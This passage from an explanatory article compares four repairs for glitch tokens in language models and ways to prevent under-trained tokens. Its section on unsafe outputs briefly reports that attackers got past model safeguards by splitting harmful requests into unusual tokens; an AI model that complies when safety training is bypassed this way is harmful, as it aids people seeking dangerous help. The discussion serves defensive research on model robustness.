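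The difficult part is choosing the smaller tokens. GlitchPatch considers every way to spell the string with normal tokens from the vocabulary, not just the pieces from which BPE built it. Suppose "cups" were a glitch token and the vocabulary also had "cup", "cu", "up", "ps" and the four letters, all of them normal. There would be six possible replacements:

- cup·s
- cu·ps
- cu·p·s
- c·up·s
- c·u·ps
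- c·u·p·s

Longer strings can have far too many replacements to test in full, so GlitchPatch first ranks them with a cheap score:

J = (failure rates of the pieces) + 0.5 × (failure rates of neighbouring pairs) + 0.02 × (extra tokens)

The failure rates come from three short prompts, and a lower score is better. If "cup" and "s" never fail on their own but fail one prompt in three as a pair, cup·s scores 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.19. If "cu" fails one prompt in three and nothing else fails, cu·p·s scores 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, so cup·s ranks higher.

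The eight best candidates then go through full tests. A candidate must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. GlitchPatch then compares its results with the original token's on twelve more prompts:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 × (extra tokens)/8

F is the number of prompts that the model now gets right but previously got wrong, R is the number that it now gets wrong but previously got right, and P is the number that it got right with the original token. The candidate with the highest U is accepted if U is above 0.05 and the model then passes four final prompts. Otherwise, the original token stays.

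This score strongly favours replacements that don't break answers the model already gets right. Suppose the model gets 4 of the 12 prompts right with the original token. One candidate fixes 7 and breaks none, and another fixes 8 and breaks 1. Both leave the model with 11 right answers and use one extra token, but the first scores 0.58 and the second 0.16.

The score also has a small flaw. It divides by P, so GlitchPatch skips any token for which the model got all twelve prompts wrong, although these tokens need repair the most. Only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens fall in this group. Ignoring the middle term for them would solve the problem, since the model has no right answers on these tokens that a repair could make wrong.

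About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens (1,473 of 29,451) have no alternative spelling. Tang and colleagues describe them as short base units or bytes, and a single-byte token can't be split further. GlitchPatch's success rate rose with the number of alternatives, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

GlitchPatch's search matters more than splitting the token. Tang and colleagues fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens, depending on the model, when they replaced each one with the two pieces that BPE had merged and changed nothing else. Splitting into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same three models.

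GlitchPatch works only on input. It can help a model repeat a string, because the model can write the string with the same smaller tokens, but it can't stop the model from producing a glitch token unprompted. For example, it wouldn't have kept Chinese gambling phrases out of the messages of OpenAI's coding agent.

### Can models read unusual splits?

A model sees almost every word split in the same way throughout training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models struggle with other splits by dividing whole prompts from 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens than usual. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept.

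| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

GlitchPatch changes only the glitch tokens in a prompt, so it should cost much less than this.

Base models handle unusual token splits far worse than chat models. Given a question split into characters, one base model began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found that models become tolerant of such splits when developers train them to follow instructions, and that separating the user's turn from the model's turn is essential. They explain that both kinds of model treat the splits as misspellings, but a base model continues the text in the same style, while a chat model answers in its own. Tang and colleagues used chat formatting for all ten models, so GlitchPatch may work less well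 on base models.

Models also tolerate non-canonical tokenization less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random splits, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its usual performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. The effect was largest in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into many pieces. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer splits their text almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split it.

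This matters for GlitchPatch because many glitch tokens come from languages other than English. GlitchPatch tests each replacement, which should filter out splits that the model can't read but may leave more tokens with no usable replacement. Tang and colleagues report fix rates by model, not by language.

Some of GlitchPatch's success may have little to do with glitch tokens, because splitting any token into smaller pieces probably helps on the length task. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting ordinary tokens into characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. But this can't explain most of the result, since GlitchPatch's average fix rate was still 82% among tokens that failed repetition.

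### How the four repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on the same ten models and the same lists of glitch tokens. A token counts as fixed if the model then passes the repetition, spelling and length tasks.

| | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | activations during every run | embeddings, once | weights of later layers | token numbers in the input |
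| Mean fix rate | 24.63% | 58.39% | 70.73% | 85.10% |
| Fix rate in the method's own paper | 50.06% | – | 86.88% | 85.10% |
| Average set-up time | 2.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 10.4 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Added response time | about 9% | none | about 1% | under 0.1% |
| Normal tokens broken, of 1.58 million | 382 | 182 | 713 | 0 |
| Unsafe outputs (23.4% without repair) | 21.2% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 6.1% |

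The dash is there because the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* gives an unsafe-output rate for GlitchEdit but no fix rate.

The GlitchPatch team ran this comparison, and its two lead authors also led the work on GlitchEdit. Only GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner come from other teams, and both did much better in their own papers. The choice of models could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because results also differ on the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.1%, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.1%.

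The higher figure is probably too generous. Fan and colleagues trained the branch on the same repetition prompts they used to find the glitch tokens, and they describe no separate prompts for testing the repair, so the figure may mostly show that the branch learned the answers it was trained on. Fan and colleagues also left out unreachable tokens and incomplete characters, while Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry. The two extra tasks don't seem to explain the gap between the figures, since GlitchCleaner averaged 68.3% when Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that fail repetition.

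The comparison may also overstate GlitchPatch's advantage, because GlitchPatch chooses replacements using repetition, spelling and length prompts, and the final test uses the same three tasks with different wording. The questions about names, copied sentences and code completions are a fairer test, because GlitchPatch doesn't use them in its search. Average accuracy on these questions was 45.2% without repair, 46.8% with GlitchProber, 51.9% with GlitchEdit, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. The methods rank in the same order as on the first three tasks, which makes the ranking much more credible. Even with GlitchPatch, the models got about a third of the answers wrong.

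The effects on speed are less certain. Fan and colleagues measured a 5% drop in speed with GlitchCleaner. A simple implementation of GlitchProber slowed Llama-2-7b-chat from 66 tokens per second to 12, far more than the 9% slowdown in the table, though a careful implementation may avoid most of this. The figure for GlitchPatch assumes that one request in ten contains a glitch token. Requests that contain one take 0.3% to 0.7% longer.

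The methods usually have little effect on a model's general ability. GlitchCleaner changed the average score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31.4% to 31.0% over five models. GlitchProber lowered it to 25.0%, but nearly all of the drop came from one model, Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. GlitchPatch changed the average score on four benchmarks by less than 0.03 percentage points in every model.

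For a company that runs its own model, GlitchPatch is the easiest repair to reverse, since deleting the table restores the original behaviour. The company has to rebuild the table after every fine-tuning or vocabulary change. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre GPUs. A customer who can send only text to a model can't choose the token numbers. Adding a space, as in "fort awesome", sometimes has a similar effect, but it changes the string.

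### Unsafe outputs after repair

GlitchEdit lowered the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87% in its own study. The *GlitchPatch* experiment in the table started from a rate about a quarter as high, so the two studies' final rates can't be compared.

GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but removed only a third of the unsafe outputs, while GlitchEdit removed 62%. This may be because GlitchCleaner's branch is trained on examples in which the right response is always to do what the user asks. The branch is active for the whole prompt, so it might make the model slightly more likely to comply with a harmful request. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

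The 6.1% that remains with GlitchPatch could come from tokens it didn't fix or from requests the models would have answered anyway, since the experiment had no baseline without glitch tokens.

Changing how text is split can weaken safety training. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work in which attackers got past a model's safeguards by choosing unusual splits of a harmful request. GlitchPatch gives attackers much less freedom because its table has only one replacement per token. But its search only tests whether the model can repeat a string, spell it and give its length, so it could choose a replacement that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer could add refusal prompts to the search with some extra computation.

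### Do repairs clean the token lists?

GlitchPatch doesn't change the lists of top tokens that researchers use to interpret features. A token's place on a feature's list depends on its logit weight, uᵢ · d, and replacing input tokens changes neither the unembedding row uᵢ nor the feature direction d. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner also leave the unembedding matrix unchanged.

GlitchEdit is a partial exception. In a model with tied embeddings, rewriting a token's input embedding also rewrites its unembedding row. If the new row is a blend of the old row and a neighbour's, with the neighbour's share equal to α, the token's logit weight is the same blend:

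w_new = (1 − α) · w_old + α · w_neighbour

In a model with tied embeddings, GlitchEdit could move under-trained tokens down a feature's token list. If such a token has a logit weight of 5 on the feature and its neighbour has 1, an equal blend of their embeddings has a weight of 3. But the token's scores would also start to follow its neighbour's, whether or not the two are related. Its embedding would point less clearly away from the hidden states, so the model might begin to output the token by accident. None of the repair papers measured the effect on token lists. In an untied model, GlitchEdit changes only the input embeddings, so the lists stay the same.

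All four repairs can change the hidden states for prompts that contain glitch tokens. This might separately help probes and other monitors that read those states, but nobody seems to have tested it. Masking or rescaling the rows is a more direct fix for token lists.

### Preventing under-trained tokens

Prevention avoids both problems, because an entry that isn't in the vocabulary has no row to distort a list. Land and Bartolo mainly recommend building the tokenizer from text that is representative of the model's training data. The best evidence is GPT-NeoX, which did this and had far fewer confirmed glitch tokens than the models that borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary. The drawback is mostly the extra planning, since the developer has to decide on the training data before building the tokenizer. The developer also gives up the convenience of a vocabulary that existing software and models already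 use.

Land and Bartolo also advise developers to process text identically when they build the tokenizer, train the model and run it, which takes care but very little computing power. They single out carriage returns and control markers written as plain text, which have caused problems in several models.

Encoding and decoding every vocabulary entry takes even less compute, and developers can do it before training starts. It would have caught the emojis that Command R's tokenizer never produces. But it finds only unreachable tokens, so it misses those that are reachable but rare.

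A developer can find rare tokens while there is still time to remove them by training a small model on a sample of the data and looking for tokens with suspicious vectors. Land and Bartolo suggest also trying a different body of text, which can reveal processing errors in the main one. This requires an extra training run and causes some delay. Small models tend to fail on more tokens than large ones, so the developer shouldn't delete every token that fails.

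Land and Bartolo propose dealing with tokens that come from a single document by limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. Chizhov and colleagues' merge rule is similar and prevented most of the failures in their experiment. The tokenizer software then has to track where each pair occurs, which ordinary BPE doesn't do.

Removing leftover fragments takes more care, as the experiment with deleted merges shows. The safe way is to let BPE build "cu" on its way to "cup", and to split "cu" again only if it is left over at the end. A model trained with this rule would never need a vector for "cu". However, misspelled and unusual words take up more tokens. The new splits are also unfamiliar to a model that has already been trained, and Ghosh and Jyothi's results suggest this could do more harm in some languages than in others.

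Another option is to keep the fragments and train the model on them. BPE-dropout does this by skipping merges at random during training. If it skips each merge with a probability of 10%, "cup" becomes "cu" and "p" about 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), so "cu" appears regularly in training. Splitting words more finely produces more tokens, so training takes more computing power. Land and Bartolo note that direct comparisons on leading models are lacking. BPE-dropout also can't help with a string that is missing from the training text, so it wouldn't have fixed " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the string never appeared there.

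Varying how text is split into tokens can also help after the main training. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on text split in several ways, which made the models more robust to unusual splits. Fine-tuning on English alone helped in other languages too. A developer could combine this with GlitchPatch, but would have to rebuild the replacement table after fine-tuning.

The most thorough solution is a model that reads raw bytes, because it has no learned vocabulary and therefore no merge fragments or stray usernames. It would still have unused entries for the few bytes that never occur in valid text, but developers know in advance which ones. Such a model is slower because an eight-letter English word takes eight steps instead of one or two, and most Chinese characters take three each. Special designs can recover some of the speed, for example by using different layers at the start and end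 of the model, but Land and Bartolo reported in 2024 that few developers had adopted them.
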